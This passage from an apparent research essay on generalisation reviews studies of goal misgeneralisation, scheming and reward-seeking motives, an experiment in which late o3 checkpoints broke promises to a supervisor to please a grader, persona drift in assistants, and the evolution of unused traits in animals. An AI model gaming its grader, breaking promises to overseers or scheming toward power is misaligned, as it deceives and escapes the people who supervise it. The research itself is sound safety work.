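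"Go right" is only a guess at what the CoinRun agent had learned. No single goal describes both parts of the agent, an actor that chose its moves and a critic that estimated future reward. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers let the agent pass through that wall, it did so all 114 times it got there, moving away from the positions its critic valued most.

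Sometimes the training reward doesn't even imply a right answer. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 percent of the trials they counted. Whether that was a mistake depends on whether the agent was supposed to seek lines or yellow things, and the reward had never distinguished between those goals.

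An agent's choices in such cases can be consistent. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to seek coloured shapes in mazes, then offered them pairs of objects. They fitted a score for each object to each agent's choices and used the scores to predict which object in a pair the agent would choose more often. The predictions were right about 90 percent of the time for pairs left out of the fitting. Each training maze contained only one object, so nothing in training had required the agents to have consistent preferences between objects.

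Shape usually influenced these agents more than colour, the opposite of the result with the yellow gem. Which feature the inductive bias favours therefore seems to depend on details of the task or the network. Brown and Young also trained many of the agents on a second object after the first. These agents kept some preference for the first object's features, even when the second object didn't share them. The old preference didn't reduce their reward in the second stage, because the first object never appeared there.

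### The behavioural selection model

Researchers can list the possible goals of an agent in a maze and build a test that tells them apart. The list for a language model could be much longer. In 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris set out the behavioural selection model, a way to narrow the possibilities by working out which motives would lead to their own survival in training. A motive here is anything that makes an AI favour actions it expects to bring about a particular result. A motive gains influence in reinforcement learning when the behaviour it causes scores well.

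The main example is a coding agent that earns reward for passing tests and for getting a high score from a reward model. An agent that cares about reward itself would do whatever scores best, and so would a schemer in Carlsmith's sense. If the schemer's long-term goal were to fill the world with paper clips, high reward would let that goal survive until deployment, when the schemer would have more power to pursue it. An agent with a mixture of narrower drives, one for passing tests and another for scoring well with the reward model, could do equally well.

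All of these agents would cheat on a faulty test if cheating earned more reward. An agent with the motive the developers intended might instead write correct code that the test rejects, and so earn less. Flaws in the reward can therefore put the intended motive at a disadvantage.

The motives lead to different behaviour after training. A schemer would try to gain power, which is useful for almost any long-term goal. A reward-seeker would probably keep following whatever rewards it found. The behaviour of a model with a mixture of drives would depend on those drives. In a later clarification, Mallen applied this to reward hacking, getting reward by exploiting flaws in the scoring. A capable agent that cares about reward might find new ways to get it, such as manipulating people. An agent that cheats out of habits that suited its training environments is unlikely to invent such strategies.

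Developers could separate some of these motives by honestly and credibly offering an AI high reward for harmful behaviour. An AI that cared only about reward would accept, while one that wanted to be deployed would refuse because it would expect the developers to remove the harmful tendency afterwards. But a schemer would refuse for the same reason, so developers who keep retraining until a model refuses such offers could select for schemers.

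The model doesn't imply that training will find the motive that scores best, since an AI may never try some kinds of cheating that would raise its score. Some motives may also be easier to learn than others. One argument for expecting schemers is that there are far more possible long-term goals than ways to care about reward. Critics reply that this count is weak evidence unless we know which goals neural networks tend to learn. An argument against expecting schemers is that a schemer has to work out why reward serves its goal, whereas a reward-seeker doesn't.

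An early objection was that the model leaves out reflection. A capable AI might examine its own motives and revise them, and the result could have little to do with what training selected. Mallen has since agreed that this is an important omission and that reflection may be the main source of an AI's motives. Culture shapes much of what people want, and Mallen expects something similar among AIs as their memory improves and they communicate more. If so, a correct account of an AI's motives at the end of training could become outdated during deployment.

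### Teaching a model opposite beliefs about its grader

The behavioural selection model suggests motives an AI might have but doesn't identify which ones a real AI has. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested for one of them, reward-seeking. They changed what a model believed about its grader, the automatic process that scores its answers, and measured how its behaviour changed. They used four checkpoints (saved versions) from one reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training.

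Some of these checkpoints openly discussed graders in their reasoning. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, describes a late checkpoint that was asked for a random odd number. A stray block of text mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. But a model can act on beliefs about its grader without writing them down. In tests designed to bring out reasoning about graders, both early and late checkpoints mentioned them in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts, although the belief experiment later found a large difference between the checkpoints.

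The researchers fine-tuned the model on invented documents describing what the grader rewarded, using the method that Slocum and colleagues had used to teach false facts. Describing this in a prompt would not have been enough, because the model might have disbelieved the claim or recognised a test. The documents never showed an AI acting on this information, so the model had no example to imitate.

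Changing only the belief about the grader would have been ambiguous. A model that learned that the grader liked double quotation marks in code might conclude that users liked them too, and use them to please the users. The researchers therefore gave the grader and another party opposite preferences. They taught one copy of the model that the grader wanted double quotes and users wanted single ones, and taught a second copy the reverse. They then calculated

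gap = rate(grader wants double, users want single) − rate(grader wants single, users want double)

where each rate is the share of programs in which that copy mostly used double quotes. If the model used double quotes purely out of habit, both copies would use them equally often and the gap would be zero. A positive gap means that the model sided with the grader.

The experiment covered three choices of coding style that have no right answer. It also compared the grader and users with OpenAI's leadership and with an invented European law that served as a control. Testing every pair of parties, in both directions and for all three styles, required 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint. The researchers compared log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), instead of percentages because a rate already close to 0 or 100 percent has little room to move.

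Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late checkpoints, whichever party the grader was paired with. The gap between two other parties changed comparatively little. The grader's gap clearly grew on short programming problems, but results were mixed on some other tasks, including a set of longer exercises that the model solved as an agent.

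A second experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then found that it couldn't finish its task without it. One copy had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task no matter what and that OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, while the other had learned the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
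|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before reading any of the documents as after reading ones that said the grader rewarded finishing, so the documents didn't teach it to break promises. It mostly stopped breaking them when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, even though it also believed the company's leadership wanted the opposite. In a test where the model was under pressure to falsify regulatory reports, the gap was again much larger for the late checkpoint.

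To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, each to please one known party. On short programming tasks, the measurement identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users seemed to favour the grader slightly. The researchers think this training was too weak to overcome the original model's tendency to favour graders.

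They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. On one style choice, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for a version of gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for a version of Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned the tricks these models had learned. Narrow cheating habits would not obviously make a model choose the grader's preferred coding style, so at least the gpt-oss-120b version seems to have learned something more general.

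The main result comes from a single training run and mostly from short coding tasks. The checkpoints had no safety training, so the result doesn't show how the version of o3 that OpenAI released would behave. A small gap would also be hard to interpret, because models often failed to use the implanted beliefs in complex tasks even when they could state them if asked.

The researchers separately examined two other explanations for the change and concluded that neither accounted for it. Later checkpoints might have absorbed the documents better, or their longer reasoning might have given them more chances to recall the documents. The steady results for pairs without the grader don't rule out the first explanation. If a model already leans slightly towards the grader and has no preference between users and European law, absorbing the documents better would strengthen only its preference for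 the grader.

Reward-seeking earns full reward whenever the grader rewards what the developers want, so more training on the same kind of reward may not remove it, and varied training may even favour it. The test also can't distinguish an AI that values reward for its own sake from a schemer that needs reward to protect another goal. Both would show a large gap because both follow the grader while it has power over them.

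## Behaviour far from the training data

Unpunished errors often appear in situations that are out of distribution, meaning unlike the model's training data. The loss was never measured on a network's outputs in these situations, but the outputs still tend to follow patterns, some of which researchers can predict.

### Reverting to a constant answer

Suppose a classifier had to give the same answer to every picture without looking at any of them. If its training data contained ten equally common classes, it would keep its loss lowest by giving each class a probability of 10 percent. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, call this the optimal constant solution. For N training examples with labels yᵢ and a loss L, it is the value of f that minimises

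(1/N) Σ L(f, yᵢ).

They found that networks' predictions often move towards the optimal constant as inputs become less familiar. In one test, a network trained mostly on photographs had to classify sketches of the same kinds of object. To measure how unfamiliar each test set was, they trained a small second model to tell it apart from the training data. The more easily this model could do so, the closer the first network's predictions were to the optimal constant. The trend held across eight datasets of images and text.

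This happens because the output for an unfamiliar input depends mostly on the network's biases. These are fixed numbers b that each layer adds after multiplying the previous layer's features by a matrix of weights W. Training makes W respond mainly to the few directions in which the training inputs vary. The features of an unfamiliar input lie largely outside those directions, so multiplying them by W gives a small result, which shrinks further in later layers. Kang and colleagues calculated what two of their networks would output from the biases of the last few layers alone, and the result was close to the optimal constant.

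The pattern has exceptions. Images altered to fool a network produced larger features than ordinary images, and the predictions moved away from the constant. The predictions of a model that estimated people's ages from photographs also moved away from the constant when the researchers scattered random bright and dark pixels over the faces. The model guessed higher ages, perhaps because it had learned to treat rough texture as wrinkles. An input can be unfamiliar as a whole and still contain something the network responds to strongly. This was true for the CoinRun agent, because the walls and obstacles looked the same after the coin had moved.

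When networks do revert to a default prediction on unfamiliar inputs, the training loss determines that default. Kang and colleagues gave networks a task with ten classes, where a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 4, and abstaining earned 0. Some networks learned to predict the points for each option. If a network ignores the picture, its best prediction for any class is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 points, which is worse than the 0 for abstaining, and these networks abstained more and more as the pictures became noisier. Ordinary classifiers earned about as many points on familiar pictures but almost never abstained on unfamiliar ones, because "abstain" had never been the correct label in their training.

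### What language models answer when they don't know

A language model already knows a great deal when fine-tuning begins. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) argue in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that its default answer therefore comes from a subset of the fine-tuning examples, the questions the pretrained model couldn't answer. The model can still lower its loss on these questions by learning what sort of answer they usually get. It then gives that sort of answer to other questions it can't answer.

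They tested this by changing only the labels on the unfamiliar examples. In one experiment, Llama 2 learned to answer multiple-choice questions. The correct options were spread evenly over A, B, C and D for familiar questions, but were half B and half C for unfamiliar ones. On new questions, the model mostly favoured the right letter when the subject was familiar, and its predictions approached half B and half C as the subject became less familiar.

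In another experiment, the researchers labelled the unfamiliar trivia questions "I don't know", and the model then gave this answer more often the harder a new question was for it. When they instead gave the same number of these labels to questions chosen regardless of familiarity, the model answered "I don't know" about equally often on easy and hard questions.

Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. A right answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3, so a blind guess among four options lost 1.75 points on average. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also lost 3 points, but abstained when there was no penalty for doing so.

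Reward models can also learn a bad default, which is to give high scores to any claim they can't check. This happens when the unfamiliar answers in their training data are mostly correct. Kang and colleagues avoided it by training a reward model on answers from Llama 2, whose unfamiliar claims were usually false. When they used this reward model to train Llama 2 to write biographies, 64 percent of the statements were true, compared with 53 percent under a reward model trained on GPT-3.5's answers. For summaries of films and books, the figures were 80 and 54 percent. When asked about the series *Sam and Friends*, a model with ordinary fine-tuning invented a small yellow dog, while the one trained with the more cautious reward model said only that it was a series of short films with puppets.

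So a modest number of examples can set a model's behaviour on a huge range of questions that training never included. But the theory describes questions the model knows nothing about, and Kang and colleagues point out that many real questions are partly familiar.

### Accuracy on the line

A default answer is still usually wrong. The best evidence that training constrains models well beyond their data comes from milder changes, where models still get many answers right. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and compared each model's accuracy on ordinary test data with its accuracy on shifted data, meaning data that came from a different source or had been altered. If training left behaviour on the shifted data largely open, models with the same ordinary accuracy should have differed widely in accuracy on the shifted data.

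For many shifts, models with similar ordinary accuracy also had similar accuracy on the shifted data. Across 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, ordinary accuracy predicted accuracy on a newly collected set of similar photographs with an R² of 0.997. For satellite images taken several years after the training images, the R² was 0.984. When the two accuracies were plotted against each other, neural networks lay on the same line as much simpler methods, and changing the length of training or the amount of data only moved a model along that line.

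With an R² this high, models with the same ordinary accuracy differ little in shifted accuracy. If the shifted accuracies had a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard deviation left after accounting for ordinary accuracy would be only about 0.8 points. The spread between seeds in the earlier stress tests is compatible with such a line, because differences of a few points between equally accurate models lower R² only slightly when the collection ranges from poor models to excellent ones.

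Miller and colleagues offer a simple theory of why the line appears. They consider two classes of data that form round clouds in a space with many dimensions. The shift shrinks the distance between the clouds by a factor α, widens them by a factor γ, and also moves them in a random direction. For a classifier that divides the space with a flat boundary, the two accuracies then approximately satisfy

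Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution and stretches the scale near 0 and 100 percent. With α/γ at 0.7, a model with 95 percent ordinary accuracy would get about 87.5 percent on the shifted data, and one with 90 percent would get about 81.5. The random movement barely matters, because in a space with many dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to whatever direction the classifier uses.

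The theory also predicts that the line can break when the shift depends on what particular models have learned, because such a shift can harm some models much more than others. It can also break when the data vary much more in some directions than in others and the shift adds equal noise in all of them. Training reveals little about the directions in which the data hardly vary, as in the earlier example of two inputs that were always equal. Plain random noise on the CIFAR-10 photographs reduced R² to 0.44, but R² was 0.93 when Miller and colleagues used noise that varied in the same directions as the photographs.

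The linear relationship between ordinary and shifted accuracy was very weak on Camelyon17, a collection of microscope images for detecting tumours. The shifted images came from a hospital absent from training, with different staining and imaging. Models with 95 percent ordinary accuracy scored anywhere from about 50 percent, which is chance, to 95 percent on the shifted images.

### Averages that hide failures

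Models that are more accurate on ordinary data can even be less accurate on shifted data. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-World Datasets*, took ten networks trained on the tumour images and retrained only the last layer of each, for one to ten passes through the data. Within nearly every network, the versions that did slightly better on ordinary images did worse on images from the new hospital. The pattern became much clearer when the researchers trained many last layers together and penalised them for relying on the same features.

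Earlier studies could easily have missed this. When Teney and colleagues pooled all ten networks and kept only the versions trained for ten passes, the downward trends disappeared, leaving a vertical band of models with similar ordinary accuracy and very different shifted accuracy. The trends within each network suggest a conflict between the training data and the new hospital's images, although the band alone looks like underspecification. The published version of the paper reports inverse correlations on several real-world datasets.

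Pooling the test examples can hide the same problem. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained up to 4,200 models per dataset. They searched the shifted test data for examples on which models with better ordinary accuracy did worse. They used some of the models to choose the examples and others to calculate the correlations.

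| Shifted data | Correlation on all examples | Correlation on selected examples | Share selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital system | 0.86 | −0.60 | 77% |
| Wildlife photographs from another camera | 0.89 | −0.77 | 16% |
| Sketches of objects | 0.81 | −0.33 | 8% |

The correlation can be negative on 55,000 of the 71,433 X-rays and still be strongly positive overall, because a correlation measures how consistent a trend is, not how steep. For example, if a better model's accuracy is 2 points lower on the 55,000 selected X-rays and 30 points higher on the rest, its overall accuracy is about 5 points higher. The drops in accuracy on the selected X-rays may therefore be small.

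The final check used separate models, which partly addresses the concern that a search this large would find such a subset in any data. The result held when the two groups of models had entirely different architectures, although its strength changed. The search also found very little in the sketches. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. The examples that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so the search wasn't just finding difficult or mislabelled images.

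It is harder to predict which examples will be affected. A category of lung-lining conditions appeared in 68 percent of the selected X-rays and 61 percent of all the shifted ones, a difference too small to identify the affected patients. Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that a strong overall correlation can be an artefact of averaging. *ODP-Bench* (2025), which compared methods for predicting accuracy on shifted data, found that the methods failed on subgroups defined by a strong misleading correlation but worked reasonably well on subgroups without one.

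### How an assistant's character changes

A disposition such as an assistant's character may be reliable in most conversations and change in a few, so accuracy is a poor guide to it. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured these changes in three open models, from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. They had each model answer the same questions in its normal character and in 275 roles, such as consultant, bard and ghost. They then subtracted the model's average internal activity in the roles from its average in the normal character, which gave a direction they call the Assistant Axis. A response's position along this axis indicates how close the model is to its normal character.

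Other AI models then played users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The three models stayed close to their normal character when helping with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions of AI and self-awareness. They also moved away from it in response to emotional confessions, requests to write in a particular voice, and demands that they describe their experiences or stop hiding behind their training. Practical questions, technical explanations and editing kept them in character.

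The position of the model's reply depended more on the user's latest message than on the earlier conversation. The content of that message predicted the reply's position with an R² of 0.53 to 0.77, but it predicted the change from the previous reply with an R² of only 0.10. After Qwen took on the role of a broker who arranged insider trading, a series of ordinary, practical requests for explanations returned it to its usual range, and it then refused the next harmful request in half of the attempts.

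The further a model was from its normal character after one turn, the more often it answered a harmful question in the next, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52 in absolute value. Leaving that character doesn't always lead to harm, since a model can play an angel as well as a demon. In one conversation, though, Qwen encouraged a simulated user's belief in having discovered a new kind of mind, even after the user mentioned that relatives were worried. Position on the axis affects behaviour and doesn't just correlate with it, since harmful answers to role-playing attacks fell by nearly 60 percent when Lu and colleagues stopped the models' internal activity from moving too far from the assistant end. Scores on tests of ability did not fall.

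The other characters seem to come from pretraining. Lu and colleagues found nearly the same main directions in a version of Gemma that had never been trained as an assistant. Post-training makes one of the available characters the default, but it may do little to shape how the model behaves when someone is grieving or insists that it is conscious. The researchers didn't examine the training data, so the experiment doesn't show whether such conversations were missing from post-training or too rare.

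The models were also smaller than the leading ones and didn't reason before answering, and the users were simulated. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from ten organisations on much longer coding sessions, and found that coding doesn't always keep a model in character. Some models changed substantially, a few of them almost immediately, while one hardly changed over as many as 1,500 steps. The changes were mostly in the models' tone and in how they described themselves. Most of these tests continued a session that another model had produced, so they may not show how far a model would drift in its own work.

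Conversation length has a clearer effect on characters that a user or developer assigns in a prompt. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites work by Li and colleagues in which an older Llama model, talking to a copy of itself, drifted significantly from its assigned character within eight rounds. This may happen because the model attends less to the original instruction as the conversation grows. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites other researchers who found that models gradually stop following a user's instructions about how to behave and eventually return to their default behaviour. Emotional conversations can have the opposite effect and pull a model away from its default.

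Models' behaviour in familiar settings can predict their average accuracy in unfamiliar ones to within a percentage point or two when the new data differ in ways unrelated to what the models have learned. It predicts much less when the new situation contains something that models respond to strongly, such as a different hospital's tissue stain or a user's distress. A developer who tested Lu and colleagues' models only on short coding conversations would have had almost no warning of how they treated vulnerable users.

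## What happens to traits in nature when selection is relaxed

For more than a century, biologists have studied what happens to traits that natural selection no longer maintains. *Relaxed selection in the wild* (Lahti, Johnson and colleagues, 2009) defines relaxed selection as the weakening or removal of a source of selection that was important in maintaining a trait. For example, darkness relaxes selection for eyesight, and the disappearance of a predator relaxes selection for defences against it.

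Lahti and colleagues found that unused traits often don't decay slowly and steadily, as most biologists still assumed in the 1990s. Biologists had expected mutations that damaged an unused trait to build up gradually because they no longer harmed the animals that carried them. But most studies that looked for selection against an unused trait found it, and some traits disappeared quickly and in large steps. These studies don't show how often unused traits decay, since researchers may look for such selection mainly where they already suspect the trait is harmful.

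### What decides a trait's fate

Many traits have drawbacks that their benefits used to outweigh. Once the benefits are gone, selection works against these traits. For example, some mosquitoes resist insecticide because they make an altered version of an enzyme that their nerves need. The altered enzyme works less well, and where there is no insecticide, resistant mosquitoes tend to be smaller, less likely to survive the winter and more likely to be eaten by predators.

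A trait's disadvantages can depend on the environment. Sticklebacks, small fish that moved from the sea into lakes, grow more slowly while building their bony armour in fresh water, but not in salt water. Disadvantages can also shrink over time. In one population of potato beetles, a disadvantage of insecticide resistance diminished between 1999 and 2005, apparently because other mutations compensated for it. A trait may therefore persist after it stops being useful if its disadvantages have had time to shrink.

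An unused trait may also share genes with one that is still useful, in which case selection for the useful trait maintains both. Lahti and colleagues call this buttressing pleiotropy (pleiotropy is one gene affecting several traits), but as of 2009 nobody had demonstrated it directly in a natural population. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) have since reported indirect evidence for it in *A Splicing Mutation in mitfa is Involved in the Depigmentation of Cavefish*. For each gene, they compared the rate of DNA changes that alter its protein with the rate of changes that don't. This ratio is near 0 when selection removes almost all the protein-altering changes and near 1 when it removes none. Genes that mainly make pigment had an average ratio of 0.547 in a pale Chinese cavefish and 0.251 in a related surface fish. For pigment genes that also have other functions, the averages were 0.246 and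 0.186, not a significant difference.

Links between traits can also speed up the loss of a trait. In the Mexican cavefish, stronger signalling by the sonic hedgehog gene produces more taste buds but makes the lens of the eye degenerate. If extra taste buds help the fish find food in the dark, selection for them will also remove the eyes over generations.

Selection can hardly act on a trait that an animal never expresses. Moose that grow up without predators are less vigilant than other moose, but mothers that lose calves to returning wolves quickly become more watchful. The capacity for vigilance had survived without use, and it did the moose little harm in the meantime.

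Once selection is relaxed, even a trait that does not reduce fitness will eventually decay through mutation. Trembling aspens, for example, can spread by cloning for long periods. Lahti and colleagues cite a comparison of clones of different ages, in which the decline in viable pollen implied that sexual fitness fell by 0.01 to 0.1 percent per year. At those rates, it would halve in roughly 700 to 7,000 years.

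### Ground squirrels without snakes

California ground squirrels have two kinds of defence against rattlesnakes. Their blood contains substances that bind the venom, and they recognise snakes, approach them cautiously and throw sand or soil at them. Some populations have lived without rattlesnakes for thousands of years, so researchers can compare how long each defence lasts.

Venom resistance declines first. Smith, Coss and colleagues (1993), in *Development of Antisnake Defenses in California Ground Squirrels (Spermophilus Beecheyi)*, report that resistance had fallen by about 59 percent in a squirrel population that had spent an estimated 9,000 years with few or no rattlesnakes. At the same proportional rate, less than 1 percent of the original resistance would remain after 60,000 years. A second population, free of rattlesnakes for about 60,000 years, had very low resistance, although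 it belonged to a different subspecies.

Recognition of snakes lasts much longer than resistance to their venom. Squirrels around Lake Tahoe have lost nearly all their resistance after an estimated 70,000 years without predatory snakes, but they still treat a rattlesnake as dangerous and throw sand at it. In *Individual variation in the antisnake behavior of California ground squirrels (Spermophilus beecheyi)*, Coss and Biardi (1997) tested 80 adults from Tahoe and nine other sites. Half came from places where rattlesnakes and gopher snakes were common, and half from places where both were rare or absent. Coss and Biardi showed each squirrel a caged snake of each species, five days apart, and all 80 squirrels recognised both snakes as a threat.

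Squirrels from sites with few or no snakes had kept their ability to recognise snakes better than the organised defence that used to follow it. They were also more agitated than squirrels from snake-rich sites, judging by how far their tail fur bristled. In squirrels from snake-rich sites, watching, signalling and throwing sand formed several coordinated patterns. In the others, the only clear relationship Coss and Biardi found was that squirrels that threw a lot of sand at one snake also threw a lot at the other.

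Arctic ground squirrels have lived without snakes for about 3 million years and have lost their defences against them. *Evolutionary Dissipation of an Antisnake System* (Goldthwaite, Coss and Owings, 1990) compared laboratory-born Arctic squirrels with California squirrels that had never met a snake. In a burrow, the California squirrels harassed a gopher snake more than twice as much as they harassed a rat. The Arctic squirrels didn't distinguish between the two, and above ground they came closer to the snake and were struck more often.

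The comparison suggests that squirrels' recognition of snakes can last for more than 70,000 years but not for 3 million. This inference assumes that the ancestors of Arctic squirrels had similar defences, and it is based on only one species that lost them. None of these studies measured whether venom resistance reduces a squirrel's survival or reproduction, so the faster loss of resistance is consistent with such a disadvantage but doesn't demonstrate it.

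Coss and Biardi suggest several reasons why squirrels still recognise snakes. Strong selection in the past may have left almost no genetic variation in this ability, and new mutations have not yet restored it. Squirrels may use some of the same perceptual processes to recognise other things that still matter to them. Many of the genes that build the brain circuits involved also build others, so a mutation that removed the fear of snakes would probably do other damage.

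### Why behaviour often outlasts anatomy

Rayner, Sturiale and Bailey (2022) collected similar cases in *The persistence and evolutionary consequences of vestigial behaviours*. They call a behaviour vestigial if selection once maintained it but it no longer brings a net benefit. On several Hawaiian islands, a parasitic fly finds male crickets by their song, and mutations that silence the males' wings have spread. The silent males still make the wing movements of singing. In one type of silent male, the effort put into these movements had not declined after about 50 generations, even though singing uses considerable energy.

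One explanation is that losing the anatomy removes much of the selection pressure on the behaviour. A silent cricket no longer attracts the fly, so its wing movements no longer expose it to that danger. Shared circuitry probably matters too, because the nerve networks that drive singing are also used in other behaviours. Many other behaviours place little burden on animals because they are seldom performed. Fear of snakes is almost no burden where there are no snakes, but an animal has to build and maintain armour even if no predator ever appears.

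The rattlesnakes of Santa Catalina Island in Mexico have only a vestige of a rattle but still shake their tails when threatened. *Paradoxical Exception to Island Tameness* (2024) argues that cases like this are a problem for the theory that rattles disappeared through relaxed selection, because the behaviour should have declined as well. But if the behaviour reduces fitness less than the rattle does, or shares more of its biological mechanisms with other traits, relaxed selection could easily remove the rattle long before the behaviour.

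Rayner and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested quantitatively whether behaviour generally lasts longer than anatomy. There are clear exceptions, such as a population of water fleas, listed by Lahti and colleagues, that stopped avoiding light when they smelled fish. This change took less than ten years after predatory fish declined. Researchers may also be more likely to report a useless behaviour that persists than one that disappears, because persistence is more surprising.

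### When chance outweighs selection

Whether a small disadvantage in fitness matters depends on population size. Each generation inherits a random sample of its parents' genes, so a gene variant can become more or less common by chance. Biologists call this drift. The selection coefficient, s, is the variant's relative advantage in fitness. The effective population size, N, is the size of an idealised population that would drift as much as the real one.

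Drift takes on the order of 2N generations to make a variant either universal or extinct. Over the same period, selection multiplies the ratio of the variant to its alternative by about

(1 + s)^(2N) ≈ e^(2Ns).

If 2Ns is much less than 1, this factor is close to 1 and selection hardly changes the odds. Drift therefore dominates when s is below roughly 1/(2N). When N is 1,000, the threshold is 0.0005. For a mutation that saves a fish a little energy, with an s of 0.0001, the factor would be only about 1.2, so the mutation's fate would depend mostly on luck. When N is 100,000, the threshold is 0.000005, and selection would strongly favour the same mutation.

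### The eyes of cavefish

Biologists have long disagreed about which of these forces made cavefish blind. The Mexican tetra lives in rivers, where it can see, and in about 30 known caves, where most populations have lost their eyes and much of their pigment. Darwin attributed such losses to disuse. In the modern version of this idea, mutations that damage the eye accumulate in the dark and spread by drift. The alternative is that blind fish do better in caves, either because eyes use a lot of energy or because the genes that reduce eyes have other benefits.

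Cartwright, Schwartz and colleagues (2017) compared these explanations mathematically in *The importance of selection in the evolution of blindness in cavefish*. Their model follows the frequency of a gene variant that causes blindness. In each generation, selection favours the variant, sighted fish arrive from the surface, and mutation creates new copies. Without selection, the frequency settles at

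q = [mQ(1 − u) + u] / [m(1 − u) + u]

where m is the share of adults that come from the surface in each generation, Q is the variant's frequency there, and u is the mutation rate. Estimates of m for these caves range from 0.0001 to 0.01. With the lowest of these, a Q of 1 percent and a u of one in a million, the blindness variant would settle at only 2 percent. Immigrants would bring in working genes much faster than mutation could break them.

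Cartwright and colleagues estimated how much selection would overcome this immigration, assuming that blindness depends on 12 genes with equal effects. A fully blind fish would need an advantage of about 48 times the immigration rate, or between 0.005 and 0.5, for the blindness variants to become the majority. Effective population sizes in the caves range from 400 to 1,400, so even an advantage of 0.005 is several times the drift threshold.

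An advantage this large should show up in experiments, but laboratory tests found no difference in survival between blind and sighted fish in the dark. Cartwright and colleagues suggest that sighted fish may instead swim towards light and leave the cave, which would have the same effect on the population as selection against them. The argument also depends on continued immigration. In a completely isolated cave, mutation alone would make the fish blind, but at the assumed rate this would take on the order of a million generations.

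The cave populations may be too young for mutation alone to have made them blind. Moran, Richards and colleagues (2023), in *Selection-driven trait loss in independently evolved cavefish populations*, estimate from the genomes of 248 fish that the cave populations separated from surface fish between 160,000 and 190,000 generations ago. Over 190,000 generations, a mutation rate of one in a million per generation would raise the average frequency of a blindness variant from 1 percent to only about 18 percent, even with no immigration. Blindness could evolve faster if damage to any one of many genes were enough to cause it.

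Moran and colleagues also looked for selective sweeps, the pattern left when a favoured variant spreads quickly and carries the neighbouring DNA with it. They found signs of sweeps in 21 percent of the genome in cave populations and 14 percent in surface populations. The affected genes included many involved in eye development, and the variants in these sweeps dated from about the time the fish entered the caves. A sudden fall in population can leave a similar pattern, though the analysis allowed for past changes in population size. A sweep in an eye gene also doesn't show that selection favoured blindness, because the gene may have had another effect that was useful in the cave.

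The best evidence for drift comes from older cavefish. *Contrasting Gene Decay in Subterranean Vertebrates* (Policarpo, Fumey and colleagues, 2020) found that 19 of 76 vision genes in a blind Cuban species contained mutations that should stop them working. Sixteen genes had one such mutation, three had two, and 57 had none, which is about what we would expect if 22 mutations fell at random on 76 equally vulnerable genes. Selection therefore seems to have stopped protecting most or all of these genes. *Convergent Evolution in Amblyopsid Cavefishes* (Brownstein, Policarpo and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar process in a North American family of fish that colonised caves at least four separate times and whose vision genes decayed over millions of years.

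In the Mexican cavefish, Policarpo and colleagues found only one broken gene among 85 vision genes, but they counted only obvious damage and examined a single genome. *The nature and distribution of putative non-functional alleles* (2024) later reported probable non-functional variants of four vision genes across 47 fish. Still, these fish are blind with nearly all their vision genes apparently intact, so the slow decay of those genes can't be the main reason they lost their eyes. Selection on a smaller number of genes that control development could have removed the eyes first. The genes for detecting light would then have had little use and could decay by drift, which would explain why cavefish provide good evidence for both selection and drift.

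### Four predictions

These cases suggest four predictions for any system under relaxed selection. To test them, researchers have to measure how much a trait reduces fitness and whether it is linked to something useful, independently of whether the trait persists. Otherwise, they could explain any trait that persists by assuming it does little harm or has such a link. Lahti and colleagues, who made similar predictions about how fast traits decay, thought too few studies of natural populations had measured these reductions in fitness well enough for a proper test.

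Traits that reduce fitness should disappear quickly, provided the reduction is well above the drift threshold. Rayner and colleagues describe a comparison between females and males in insects and other arthropods that have stopped reproducing sexually. Females that still court and mate waste energy they could use to produce offspring. The few remaining males contribute almost no offspring, so their courtship has little effect on evolution, however much energy it uses. As expected, sexual traits have generally decayed more in the females.

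Neutral traits should decay slowly, at a rate that depends on how often mutations damage them. A trait that needs many working genes should therefore decay sooner than one that needs only a few.

A trait linked to something useful should persist as long as the link and the use remain. But if the trait itself reduces fitness, selection will favour any mutation that breaks the link.

Selection should not act on traits that aren't expressed, although mutations can still damage them. A population of Atlantic mollies, a small Mexican fish, has lived in a completely dark cave for up to 10,000 years. Their eyes have become smaller, but males from the cave still chose mates by sight in a lit laboratory.

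## Whether unpunished errors drift at random

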